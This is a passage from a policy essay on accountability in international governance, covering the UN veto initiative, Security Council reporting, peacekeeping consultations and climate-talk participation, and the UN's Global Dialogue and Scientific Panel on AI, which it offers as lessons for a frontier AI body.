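2. The President of the General Assembly must convene a formal meeting within 10 working days to debate the situation that the vetoed text concerned. This duty lapses if the Assembly meets in an emergency special session on the same situation.
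3. The Assembly invites the Council to send it a special report on the veto at least 72 hours before the debate.
4. The vetoing states may speak first, and other members follow.

Emergency special sessions date from a 1950 resolution, Uniting for Peace, which lets the Assembly meet within 24 hours when a veto, or the threat of one, stops the Council from acting. The Assembly can adjourn such a session and resume it years later. It opened the current session on the Palestinian territories in 1997 and the one on Ukraine in 2022.

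Only some of the steps in resolution 76/262 are compulsory:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The President convenes a debate within 10 working days | Compulsory, unless an emergency special session covers the situation |
| The vetoing state speaks first | A right, with no duty to speak or attend |
| The Council sends a special report | By invitation |
| The Assembly votes on a response | Not mentioned |

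The Assembly can give orders to its own president, but not to the Council or its members. It therefore "decides" when to meet and who may speak first, but only "invites" the Council to report. The UN Charter requires the Council to submit annual reports and, "when necessary", special ones, but it doesn't define when a special report is necessary.

*Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, notes a common misconception that a vetoing state has to explain itself to the Assembly. Even some of the initiative's supporters spoke as if it did. On the day the Assembly adopted the initiative, Japan's delegate said that permanent members could no longer cast vetoes without explaining them to the entire membership.

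### How Liechtenstein won the debate but not a duty to explain

Small states had asked for more in 2012, when Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland proposed a resolution under which permanent members would explain each veto in writing and refrain from vetoing action against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The permanent members strongly opposed it. The UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority, and the sponsors withdrew it.

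Liechtenstein and a group of other countries began work on a more modest text around 2020, then put it aside during the pandemic. They revived it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a draft resolution condemning the invasion. Liechtenstein's ambassador, Christian Wenaweser, argued that the Council acts on behalf of all UN members, so all of them should have a voice when it cannot act. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 April 2022. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution*, lists 83 co-sponsors.

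The permanent members took different positions:

- The United States co-sponsored the resolution and said it would take part in debates on its own vetoes.
- The United Kingdom co-sponsored it, and pointed out that it had not used its veto since 1989.
- France also co-sponsored it, but warned that the Assembly could not become a judge of the Council or its members.
- China did not block the text, but expected it to cause procedural confusion.
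- Russia rejected it as an attempt to put pressure on the Council. It said that permanent members already explained their vetoes in the Council, so repeating the explanation would add nothing.

Three permanent members, Britain, France and the United States, may have sponsored a check on their own power because they expected it to affect them very little. Security Council Report suggests that the resolution drew attention to Russia's obstruction over Ukraine and would rarely affect Britain and France, which had not cast a veto for more than thirty years. France was also under pressure because the other 26 EU members had signed. Most American vetoes concern Israel and the Palestinians, a subject the Assembly already debated often.

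Several governments thought the sponsors had consulted them badly. Indonesia complained of a "take-it-or-leave-it" approach, and Belarus said the only exchange of views, held a week before the adoption, was a formality. The operative paragraphs adopted in April are very close to those in the UN General Assembly's 22 March *Draft resolution on the question of the veto* (2022). The sponsors did accept some changes, and Papua New Guinea thanked them for including new elements, particularly on the Charter article that governs voting in the Council.

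Some states also objected that the debates are automatic. Thailand argued that this takes the decision to meet away from member states, and the Philippines said that not every veto calls for a response from the Assembly. But automatic debates are valuable to small states, because none of them has to risk offending a great power by asking for one. They also make it harder for critics to choose which vetoes to discuss.

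### Fourteen debates and no resolutions

The United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, last updated 30 August 2026) lists 20 occasions since April 2022 on which permanent members vetoed a draft resolution or an amendment. The Assembly debated 14 of them under the new rule and dealt with the other six in emergency special sessions.

| Vetoing states | Occasions | Debates under resolution 76/262 | Emergency special sessions |
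|---|---|---|---|
| Russia alone | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| United States alone | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| China and Russia together | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 6 |

The most recent veto on the list was on 7 April 2026, when China and Russia blocked a draft resolution on maritime security in and near the Strait of Hormuz. The Assembly debated the veto nine days later.

The compulsory part of the rule has worked reliably. The Assembly began every debate between six and ten working days after the veto. Vetoing states don't have to attend, but Security Council Report found in March 2026 that every permanent member that cast a veto had chosen to speak at the debate that followed.

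None of the 14 debates led the Assembly to adopt a resolution.

### The Council's special reports

The Council has taken up the invitation to report. The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds First-Ever Debate on Historic Veto Resolution* reports that Denmark's delegate, speaking for the Nordic countries in April 2023, said the Council had produced a special report after each veto of the first year. The Council also reported on the American veto of 18 October 2023 in its *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2023), although that matter went to an emergency special session. The United Nations' *Summary of the 15th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) cites a special report on the American veto of September 2025, and the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript for April 2026 lists one for the debate on the Strait of Hormuz.

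These reports can be very short. On 18 April 2024 the United States vetoed a draft resolution on admitting Palestine as a full UN member. The UN Security Council reported the veto in its *Letter dated 23 April 2024 from the President of the Security Council* (2024). The letter identifies the draft, lists how each member voted, states that a permanent member's vote against had defeated it, and refers readers to the record of the meeting. It gives no reasons for the veto. The report comes from the Council as a whole, whose members would probably struggle to agree on more than the facts.

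### A worked case: Sudan, November 2024

On 18 November 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution calling for an end to hostilities and the protection of civilians in Sudan, where war had broken out in April 2023. The procedure then ran as intended: the Assembly held its debate on 26 November, six working days later, and its president issued a summary.

Gaston, Hinkhouse and Nickel (2025) point out in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 79th Session* that the Assembly could have gone further by adopting parts of the vetoed draft as its own recommendations, such as the calls for a humanitarian pause and access for aid. It had passed similar provisions during an earlier war in Sudan in the 1990s. This time no government proposed a resolution.

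Two days after the Russian veto, the United States vetoed a draft resolution on the war in Gaza. The Assembly took up the veto in its emergency special session on the Palestinian territories and demanded an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire, using language from the vetoed draft. The demand was not binding, and the United States vetoed another Gaza draft the following June, but the Assembly had taken its own position.

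The type of session may explain some of this difference. Just Security's *The U.N. General Assembly's Veto Initiative Turns One. Is it Working?* found a similar contrast in the initiative's first year. In the debates on North Korea and Syria, governments criticised the veto but proposed no action by the Assembly. In the emergency session on Ukraine, they asked what the Assembly could do, and the Assembly declared Russia's referendums in occupied territory invalid. The Assembly later recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023.

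But the Assembly can act without an emergency session, as it did in 2016 when it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. Governments were also ready to draft texts and gather votes on Gaza and Ukraine, but apparently not on Sudan. A rule can put a subject on the agenda, but a government still has to sponsor a resolution.

### Has the initiative reduced vetoes?

Singapore's delegate said in 2023 that the resolution could discourage vetoes. Wenaweser conceded that the prospect of accountability would not deter every veto.

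The veto counts can support either side. Sweden's delegate said in April 2022 that vetoes had blocked the Council 17 times in the previous five years, or about 3.4 times a year. The United Nations University lists 20 occasions in the next 52 months, or about 4.6 a year. But 16 of them came before the end of 2024, a rate of six a year, and only four in the 20 months after that, a rate of 2.4.

The rise and fall in vetoes are weak evidence of the initiative's effect. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine produced many of the vetoes and would have divided the Council under any rule. The count also depends on how many drafts governments put to a vote. If they stop proposing drafts they expect to fail, the count will fall even if the permanent members are no more willing to compromise.

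If the initiative works well, it might increase the number of vetoes. Wenaweser hoped it would embolden elected members of the Council to propose texts that most governments wanted. Just Security urged governments to force a vote even when they knew they would lose, because only a veto triggers a debate. In September 2025 all ten elected members together proposed a draft on Gaza, which won 14 votes, but the United States vetoed it. Nobody can tell whether the elected members would have proposed it without the initiative, but anyone judging the initiative by the number of vetoes would count this as a failure.

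The count omits vetoes that permanent members threaten but do not cast. In April 2023, after airstrikes by Myanmar's military killed more than 100 civilians, Britain circulated a draft press statement instead of a resolution. Just Security presumes that Britain knew a resolution would fail. The Council could not agree even on the statement, and since nobody had cast a veto, the Assembly had no duty to meet. Security Council Report suggests that a think tank or university could keep a systematic record of such threats, although this would be hard because governments often make them in private.

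In the cost model, the debate slightly raises E, the cost of explaining a refusal. A few hours of criticism will rarely outweigh a permanent member's interest in a war that it or a close ally is fighting. If the initiative deters any vetoes, it probably does so on matters the permanent member cares less about. These cases are hard to detect because no veto is cast.

### Does it produce better explanations?

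The initiative has given governments a regular chance to hear a permanent member defend its veto and to reply on the record. At the first debate, Costa Rica's delegate said that the Assembly was ending a "monologue" by the Council. In 2023 the Assembly's president promised to send the records of these debates to the Council's president.

It is much less clear that the explanations have improved. Russia objects that they repeat what members have already told the Council. This is partly fair, since the resolution sets no standard for an adequate explanation and nobody has to answer the points other governments raise. UN News' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador dismissed the resolution as self-promotion that year. Later in 2024 Brazil, which has no veto, complained that many of the meetings served to amplify accusations,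 according to the United Nations' *On Heels of Two Vetoes Cast in Security Council*.

One apparent success came in July 2022, after Russia vetoed the renewal of a system for delivering aid across the border into Syria. Denmark told the Assembly that the collective voice of the Council's elected members may have helped the Council reach a compromise. But the Council agreed on the compromise before the Assembly met, so the debate itself can't have caused it. The prospect of a debate might have helped, though the permanent members also had other reasons to settle.

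### Resolution 79/327: from summaries to recommendations

On 5 September 2025, the Assembly tried to make the debates more useful by adopting resolution 79/327, *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly*. Its presidents had already been writing informal summaries of the debates. The Assembly asked them to continue and to include "recommendations for action" based on what governments said. It also invited the Council to keep sending special reports.

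This gives the Assembly's president the task of turning speeches into proposals. The president can now write that several governments wanted the Assembly to send an investigator or ask for a legal opinion, and a government that agrees can draft a resolution based on that. But no government has to do so, and the Assembly does not have to vote on the recommendations.

The Assembly has held two veto debates since then, on Gaza in October 2025 and on the Strait of Hormuz in April 2026, and neither led to a resolution. Two cases are too few to judge the change. Less than a week before the Gaza veto, the Assembly had endorsed a detailed plan for a two-state solution by 142 votes to 10, so it may have had little to add.

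Other proposals would go further. Security Council Report describes a suggestion for a standing working group that would help governments prepare a resolution after each veto. A UN official told the organisation that this might only add bureaucracy to what willing governments already do. In 2023 Portugal supported putting matters before the Assembly for action as soon as the Council fails to act. An automatic vote on the vetoed text would be one way to do this. It would make every government take a position, although some sponsors might prefer no vote to a narrow defeat.

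### The Council's annual report

The Council also has a much older duty to report, which is binding, unlike the invitation in resolution 76/262. Article 24(3) of the Charter requires it to submit annual reports to the Assembly, and Article 15 requires the Assembly to receive and consider them. But governments have long complained that the reports list meetings and documents with little analysis. The Charter requires only that they include an account of the measures the Council has decided on or taken, so a Council that failed to agree on any response to a war could comply by listing its meetings.

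Resolution 79/327 notes some improvements. The Council's annual report now has a chapter on the special reports about vetoes, and its introduction has more information on how vetoes are used. Each January, governments can give their views at an informal meeting before the Council finishes the introduction. This lets them influence the Council's account of its own work, although the Council still writes it.

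### The UK Climate Change Committee

Under the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, independent experts, rather than the executive, assess the country's progress on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. The Act sets a target for emissions in 2050 and requires ministers to set legal limits, called carbon budgets, for each five-year period on the way. The experts, who form the Climate Change Committee, report to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course to meet the budgets and the target, and what more it needs to do. The report is normally due by 30 June, and the government must respond to its points by 15 October.

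| | Debates after a veto | The Council's annual report | The Climate Change Committee's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the executive | Other governments, in speeches | Nobody; the Council describes its own work | An independent committee |
| What they measure it against | No agreed standard | No agreed standard | Carbon budgets and the 2050 target |
| Whether the executive must answer | No | No | Yes, by a fixed date |

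The fixed targets make evasion harder. In its 2024 report, the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet the UK's 2030 target. The government could dispute the calculation or change its plans, but it couldn't just reply that it had considered the matter carefully. The Security Council has no comparable target, because governments disagree about what it should have done in each crisis. An AI safety body would fall somewhere in between. An independent reviewer could check whether the body had tested every model it promised to test, but would find it harder to measure whether the body had weighed the interests of small states fairly.

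The committee can't force ministers to follow its advice, but courts can enforce other duties in the Act. The High Court ruled the government's climate plans unlawful in 2022 and again in 2024. Parliament can also amend or repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal it if the party returned to power.

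## What consulted states need before they can speak effectively

The rules described so far assume that advisers can produce useful advice while the executive can still act on it, but many governments can't. They may hear about a decision too late, lack the documents behind it, have nobody to send to the meeting, or fail to agree with each other on what to ask for. When a consultation is open to the public, the executive also has to work out which submissions are real.

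### Timing: the countries that supply peacekeepers

The Security Council sets the tasks of each UN peacekeeping operation in a mandate, which it renews from time to time. Many of the soldiers come from countries with no seat on the Council. These countries have more leverage than most advisers because they can refuse to send troops. Some also make a legal argument based on Article 44 of the UN Charter, according to Security Council Report. The article requires the Council to invite a state to join in decisions about the use of its forces before calling on it to provide them. It covers enforcement action, not ordinary peacekeeping, so these states appeal to its spirit.

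The Council began meeting troop contributors regularly in the 1990s, after troop deployments rose from around 10,000 in 1991 to almost 80,000 in 1993. By January 2001, India, Nepal and Pakistan were complaining that the meetings had become a ritual. That June the Council adopted resolution 1353, in which it promised to hold formal private meetings with contributors before extending a mandate.

The UN Security Council could keep this promise without giving contributors a chance to change anything. It held the meetings very close to the vote, sometimes on the same day, when the draft was already final. In 2004 ten countries, three of them Council members, wrote that the meetings had little or no relevance to the Council's decisions. In 2010 the Council started scheduling them an average of nearly two weeks before the vote. The Council's 2024 working methods call for a meeting "preferably one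 week" before it considers a renewal.

The terms of a peacekeeping mandate can change substantially in less than two weeks. Security Council Report's *UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL)* (2025) describes how France, the "penholder" that drafts the Council's texts on Lebanon, circulated a first draft of the mandate's renewal on 15 August 2025. Members discussed it on 18 and 19 August, France revised it twice, and the Council voted on 28 August. The first draft made the force's withdrawal depend on conditions in Lebanon. The final text set an end date, which the United States had demanded.

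On that timetable, a meeting two weeks before the vote would have come a day before the first draft. Contributors would have had no text to comment on, but France could still have written their concerns into its draft. A meeting one week before the vote would have come after two rounds of talks, so contributors would have been asking Council members to reopen a bargain.

In 2015 a high-level UN panel on peace operations concluded that the lack of effective dialogue had frustrated all sides and affected how missions carried out their mandates. That December the Security Council admitted that its consultations with contributors did not meet its own expectations, but during negotiations on that statement, France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed language about sharing draft resolutions with contributors. In 2018 Security Council Report concluded that more than twenty years of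 effort had produced good language but poor implementation.

The Council has also neglected to consult when the stakes were unusually high. In March 2013 it created a brigade in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to carry out offensive operations against armed groups, a major departure from traditional peacekeeping. Pakistan, the largest contributor, could raise concerns because it happened to be on the Council, but the Council held no broad consultation with contributors that were not members.

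Contributors bear some of the blame. Other states complain that some are passive in meetings, bring little information from the field and prefer to raise problems privately. In a UN Security Council debate (*United Nations peacekeeping operations*, 2019), Alexandra Novosseloff, a researcher on peace operations, proposed that the Council meet about ten main contributors to a mission when the penholder starts work on renewing the mandate, and publish no account of the discussion. This would probably make the advice franker, but outsiders could not compare it with the mandate afterwards.

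In March 2026 the General Assembly's committee on peacekeeping was still asking the Council to follow the procedures of resolution 1353 when it changes a mandate, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026). Such committees often repeat old language, so the request is weak evidence about current practice. But troop contributors still have no firm right to see a draft, even though they have had a written promise and leverage for 25 years.

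### Information: what to disclose, and to whom

At a minimum, advisers need the draft decision, the main evidence for it, and the date by which they must respond. Countries that contribute peacekeepers should get the Secretary-General's report on a mission at least four working days before the UN Security Council considers it. The rule on drafts is much weaker, since Council members only "agree to consider" making them available to non-members "as appropriate". Council members acknowledge the principle that they themselves should have full access to relevant documents.

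The European Union has a stronger rule, which the European Parliament can enforce in court. The Parliament has no right to vote or be consulted on international agreements that concern only foreign and security policy, but the treaties require the Council of ministers to keep it fully informed at every stage. In 2011 the EU signed an agreement with Mauritius on the transfer of suspected pirates, and the Council took about three months to send the Parliament the text. The European Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision over this delay in 2014 (Case C-658/11), but kept the agreement in force so that trials could continue.

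Some material is too sensitive to send to almost two hundred governments. A frontier AI body might hold test results that show how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, or technical secrets that a company shared in confidence. Governments can't judge the body's decisions if it withholds everything, but companies will probably stop cooperating if it discloses everything.

The EU has used cleared representatives to deal with this problem. Under a 2002 agreement, the Council can show sensitive security and defence documents to a special committee of five members of the European Parliament, including the chair of its foreign affairs committee. The other members do not see them. The Security Council's sanctions Ombudsperson can similarly read confidential material that governments agree to share, while the person on the sanctions list cannot.

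Cleared representatives can tell their colleagues whether the evidence seems to support a decision, but they often can't say why, so everyone else has to trust them. A capability-holder whose security service vets the representatives can also exclude its strongest critics.

Every government can read a summary, but the executive chooses what to leave out. Summaries and access for cleared representatives work better together, because the representatives can compare the summary with the original and state publicly whether it is fair, without revealing anything secret.

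### Money and staff: the UN climate talks

Every party to the UN climate convention may speak at its annual conference, but some can send far more people than others. *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* reports that at the 2024 conference in Baku, Azerbaijan, the host, registered 1,130 participants, Russia 757, Brazil 649 and Nicaragua two. The largest figures overstate the gap, since hosts always register many people and a delegation can include security guards and technical staff. But the conference runs many meetings in parallel, and two delegates can follow at most two at once.

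The countries with the most at stake do not necessarily send the largest delegations. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?* found that from 1995 to 2015, a country's resources and its interest in cutting fossil fuel emissions helped determine the size of its delegation, but there was only limited evidence that its vulnerability to climate change did. Countries farther from the conference reliably sent smaller delegations, so the choice of host city affects who can take part.

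The gap has narrowed somewhat. Since the Paris conference of 2015, the average delegation from low-income and lower-middle-income countries has grown considerably, according to *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations*, although the reasons are unclear. Small delegations can also compensate for their size. Klock and Castro (2022) examined three ways to do this: adding delegates from outside government, sending experienced negotiators, and keeping the same people from year to year so that each can specialise. Adding outside delegates is cheap, but those paid by a campaign group or company may have interests of their own.

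It is harder to show that more delegates bring more influence. *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations* compared states' original positions on eight issues with the state of the talks, and gave more weight to the issues each delegation cared about most. Powerful states did better, and so did states more vulnerable to climate change. The second finding is encouraging for small states because it suggests that a state with a strong claim can have some influence without being powerful. But Dür's criticism of judging influence by how close a state's position is to the result applies here too.

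Wealthy countries can afford large delegations and also have other ways to influence a negotiation, so simply comparing delegation size with influence would give the delegates too much credit. Tarlea and Castro, in *Who sits at the table?*, add that size alone doesn't show who the delegates are or what roles they have. For AI this may matter more than headcount, because one person who can find the flaw in a technical evaluation would be more useful to a small government than ten who can't.

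Small states can share such people. The Alliance of Small Island States, for example, lets its members divide up the climate negotiations and speak through common representatives. The climate convention also has a fund to help poorer countries send delegates, but it relies on voluntary contributions, so the amount available can change from year to year.

### A common position: unanimity or a majority

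Advice that nobody opposes is hard to dismiss, because the executive can't point to a government that agrees with the executive. This is one reason ICANN gives special protection only to GAC advice without a formal objection. The disadvantage is that a single member can block such advice by objecting.

In June 2017, Greece blocked an EU statement criticising China's human rights record at the UN Human Rights Council, calling the criticism unconstructive. Critics pointed to Chinese investment in Greece, including the port of Piraeus. Whatever the motive, the other 27 member states could not speak in the EU's name. A capability-holder that wanted to silence a consultative committee would likewise need to persuade only one member.

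The problem gets worse as membership grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 190 governments has a 1% chance of objecting to a piece of advice, and that they decide independently. The chance that none objects is 0.99 multiplied by itself 190 times, or about 15%. With 30 governments it would be about 74%. The committee can improve its chances by ignoring an objection that too few others support:

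| Objections needed to block the advice | Chance that 190 governments can agree |
|---|---|
| One | 15% |
| Two | 43% |
| Three | 70% |

Governments bargain over the text, and many keep quiet about things that hardly affect them, so their chances of agreeing may be much higher than if each decided independently. But the easiest way to satisfy the last objector is often to make the advice vaguer, and the executive can then claim to have followed the advice whatever it does.

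Majority advice is easier to produce and can be more specific, but it is also easier to dismiss, particularly if the minority includes the states whose cooperation the executive needs. A vote of 150 to 5 might not move an AI body if the five were the capability-holders. Majority voting, like the EU's yellow card, also does little for a state with an unusual problem.

The rule for adopting advice should therefore depend on what the advice can do. If it can block the executive or take effect by default, requiring near-unanimity is a reasonable safeguard. If it only obliges the executive to reply, there is little reason to let one government suppress it. Requiring two or three objectors to block advice seems a good compromise, though a powerful state could probably find the one or two allies it needed.

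### Fake comments and mass campaigns

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, and received more than 22 million. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, many of them from marketing firms that used real people's names without their consent. The attorney general did not find that the companies knew about the fraud. One 19-year-old student used software to submit over 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

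The fake comments gave politicians and journalists a false picture of public opinion and made the genuine ones harder to find. In principle, they should not have mattered much, because American agencies have a legal duty to answer significant points, not to count votes, and a point is just as good if only one person makes it.

Software can easily find identical comments, so an agency can group them and read one copy. This works less well when a language model words every comment differently. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models had already helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024. Most of the AI-assisted complaints presumably came from real people who wanted help with their writing, so an agency that rejected everything that looked AI-written would exclude many of them.

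A dispute in California shows why the sender's identity is a separate question. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had used an AI-powered campaign platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The sample does not show how many comments were fake, or that fake comments changed the result, since the rules also had many genuine opponents.

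Officials also use AI to sort submissions. In May 2025 the British government announced that its tool, Consult, had grouped more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures by theme, with results nearly identical to those of officials. The government built the tool, so independent tests would be more convincing. Sorting by theme makes it less useful to send the same argument thousands of times. But the software might put a rare, important objection into a broad category where nobody reads it. Officials can reduce this risk by reading every comment that fits its category badly, and a sample of the rest.

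Fraud of this kind is a smaller problem when only governments take part, because the body can require each submission to come through an official channel. The number of submissions could still be a problem. A small ministry could use AI to comment on technical papers it would otherwise have to ignore, but a government that wanted to delay a decision could use it to submit hundreds of plausible objections.

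### What a charter can guarantee

An international body's founding charter can settle some of these conditions in advance, but others depend on what governments do every year afterwards.

| Condition | What a charter can require | What still depends on money or goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A minimum period between publishing a draft and voting on it | The executive's willingness to change the draft |
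| Information | A list of documents to disclose, and access for cleared representatives | Honest summaries, and fair decisions about clearance |
| Money and staff | A share of the regular budget for delegates and technical advice | Members paying their contributions, and governments keeping trained staff |
| A common position | The voting rule, and publication of dissenting views | Members' willingness to compromise and resist outside pressure |
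| Authenticity and volume | Official channels for governments, and disclosure of who organised a mass campaign | Staff and software to check and sort submissions |

Timing and information are the easiest to guarantee, because anyone can check whether a document arrived by a certain date. But a deadline also needs a consequence for missing it. Since 2015, New Zealand, France and others have held informal meetings with troop contributors to make up for the weaknesses of the formal ones, but Security Council Report's *Peacekeeping* (2019) found that the informal meetings depended on the willingness of the penholder or an engaged elected member. A charter could instead make a vote invalid if the executive had not published the draft in time, with an exception for emergencies.

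Money is harder to guarantee. Paying delegates' costs from the regular budget is safer than relying on donations, but the largest contributors can still pay late or press for cuts. In a frontier AI body, those contributors would probably include the capability-holders, so small governments might depend on funding from the states they most need to question for the staff who help them prepare those questions.

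## Who is consulted in international AI governance today

As of October 2026, no international body can decide whether a company may train or release a frontier AI system. Companies make those decisions, and a few national governments have some power over them. Everyone else can give their views in several forums, most of which are less than two years old.

The rules described in earlier sections suggest four questions to ask about each forum: whether anyone must respond to the advice, whether the people consulted can delay a decision, whether the decision-makers must report to anyone, and what happens if nobody acts.

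### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments and other interested groups meet once a year, for up to two days, to discuss international cooperation on AI. The Dialogue covers only non-military AI, and its topics include safety, human rights, open-source models and help for countries that lack the means to develop AI.

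The first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the number at more than 170. The organisers had consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, and that most other groups put safety first.

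Publicity for the session, carried by the news site IT-Online, promised every government an equal seat and "full standing to shape outcomes". The main outcome, however, was a summary of the discussions to serve as a basis for the following year's talks. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and one of the two co-chairs, described this plan on the opening day when a journalist asked whether to expect anything concrete. She also pointed to an online hub where governments and organisations can list voluntary projects, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026).

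The co-chairs have since published their summary, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity instead of relying on access alone.
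- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

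None of the four includes a specific request to a particular government or company, so a capability-holder could agree with all of them without changing its plans.

Even if the summary had been more specific, nobody would have had to respond to it, because the Dialogue is not attached to an executive body. The resolution "encourages" UN agencies to consider the Dialogue's contributions when they help countries build AI capacity, but it contains no comparable request to AI companies or the governments that regulate them. No decision has to wait for the Dialogue, so its participants can't delay one. Nobody is required to report on what happens after the co-chairs summarize the discussion.

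In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups had set out what they wanted from the co-chairs' summary. They asked for a precautionary approach as the baseline for developing AI, and for a list of uses that may deserve a ban or moratorium, such as biometric mass surveillance. The summary's four areas of convergence include neither. The coalitions had no right to an explanation, though the co-chairs may have had a good reason, since they were describing what participants agreed on and many governments would have objected.

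The coalitions also complained that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. For the next session, they want help with visas for people from developing countries and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

The General Assembly had considered a more ambitious process. Under a June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025), the Assembly's president would have appointed two facilitators to lead consultations on a separate resolution about AI governance. The Assembly would have adopted it before its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement from which the Dialogue originated. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that negotiators changed this paragraph in July. Instead, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will seek governments' agreement on "common understandings" about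 priorities, which will inform the review.

A General Assembly resolution on AI governance would not have bound anyone either. But governments would have had to take a position on its text, and the public could have compared that position with what the governments did later.

The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual but makes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027, and says that the General Assembly "may" decide on its continuation during the 2027 review. Participants in an off-the-record discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. If they are right, it will end after that meeting unless governments act to keep it. The General Assembly could renew it by a vote if there is no consensus,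 but renewal without the capability-holders might have little value.

### "A performative seat at the table"

At another UN event in Geneva that week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give developing countries real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She replied that the UN is always the sum of its 193 member states, and that finding agreement among them is "almost impossible". She also said that governments would never be able to build the UN again.

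This was a frank description of the UN's difficulties, but explaining why the UN can't easily offer anything better does not refute the charge that the seat is performative.

Baerbock had been more hopeful at the press conference on 6 July. She said that governments didn't have to wait for all 193 UN member states to agree, because smaller alliances had acted first on climate and human rights. She also cited India, which had objected when people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs. By her account, the threat of losing access to the Indian market got the feature disabled very quickly.

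In terms of the cost model, India attached serious consequences to refusal. It could do this because of its own laws and enormous market, neither of which depends on UN meetings. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which will co-chair the next Dialogue, has about 50,000 people. Its government could make such a threat credible only by acting with many other governments.

The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, insisted in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies could not decide the governance of AI alone. One reason to value the Dialogue is that it gives countries that share this view a regular occasion to find allies and work out what they want instead.

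*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, argues that most international work on AI has taken place in national and regional initiatives or in fairly exclusive groups such as the G7. It suggests that the Dialogue could connect these efforts by giving governments a place to compare their approaches, argue about them and, where appropriate, make them compatible.

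The scholars also read the governments' statements and found large differences. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI policy to rest on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, nor did Japan or Türkiye. The scholars thought governments could make real commitments on one subject, access to AI technology and the ability to govern it.

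*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when there are fewer other ways to cooperate. Several people at the off-the-record discussion were also fairly positive, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries' governments to shape AI governance. Others thought the talks had been too abstract.

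These are good reasons to hold the meeting, and a committee that has never met is unlikely to make good use of stronger rights later. But the reasons concern what the consulted governments can learn from one another, and there is no sign yet that the Dialogue has changed a capability-holder's decision. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. A single two-day session is also very little evidence from which to judge the Dialogue's influence.

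### The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

Resolution 79/325 also created a panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist.

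The panel presented its preliminary report at the Geneva session. The report says that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also estimates that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind.

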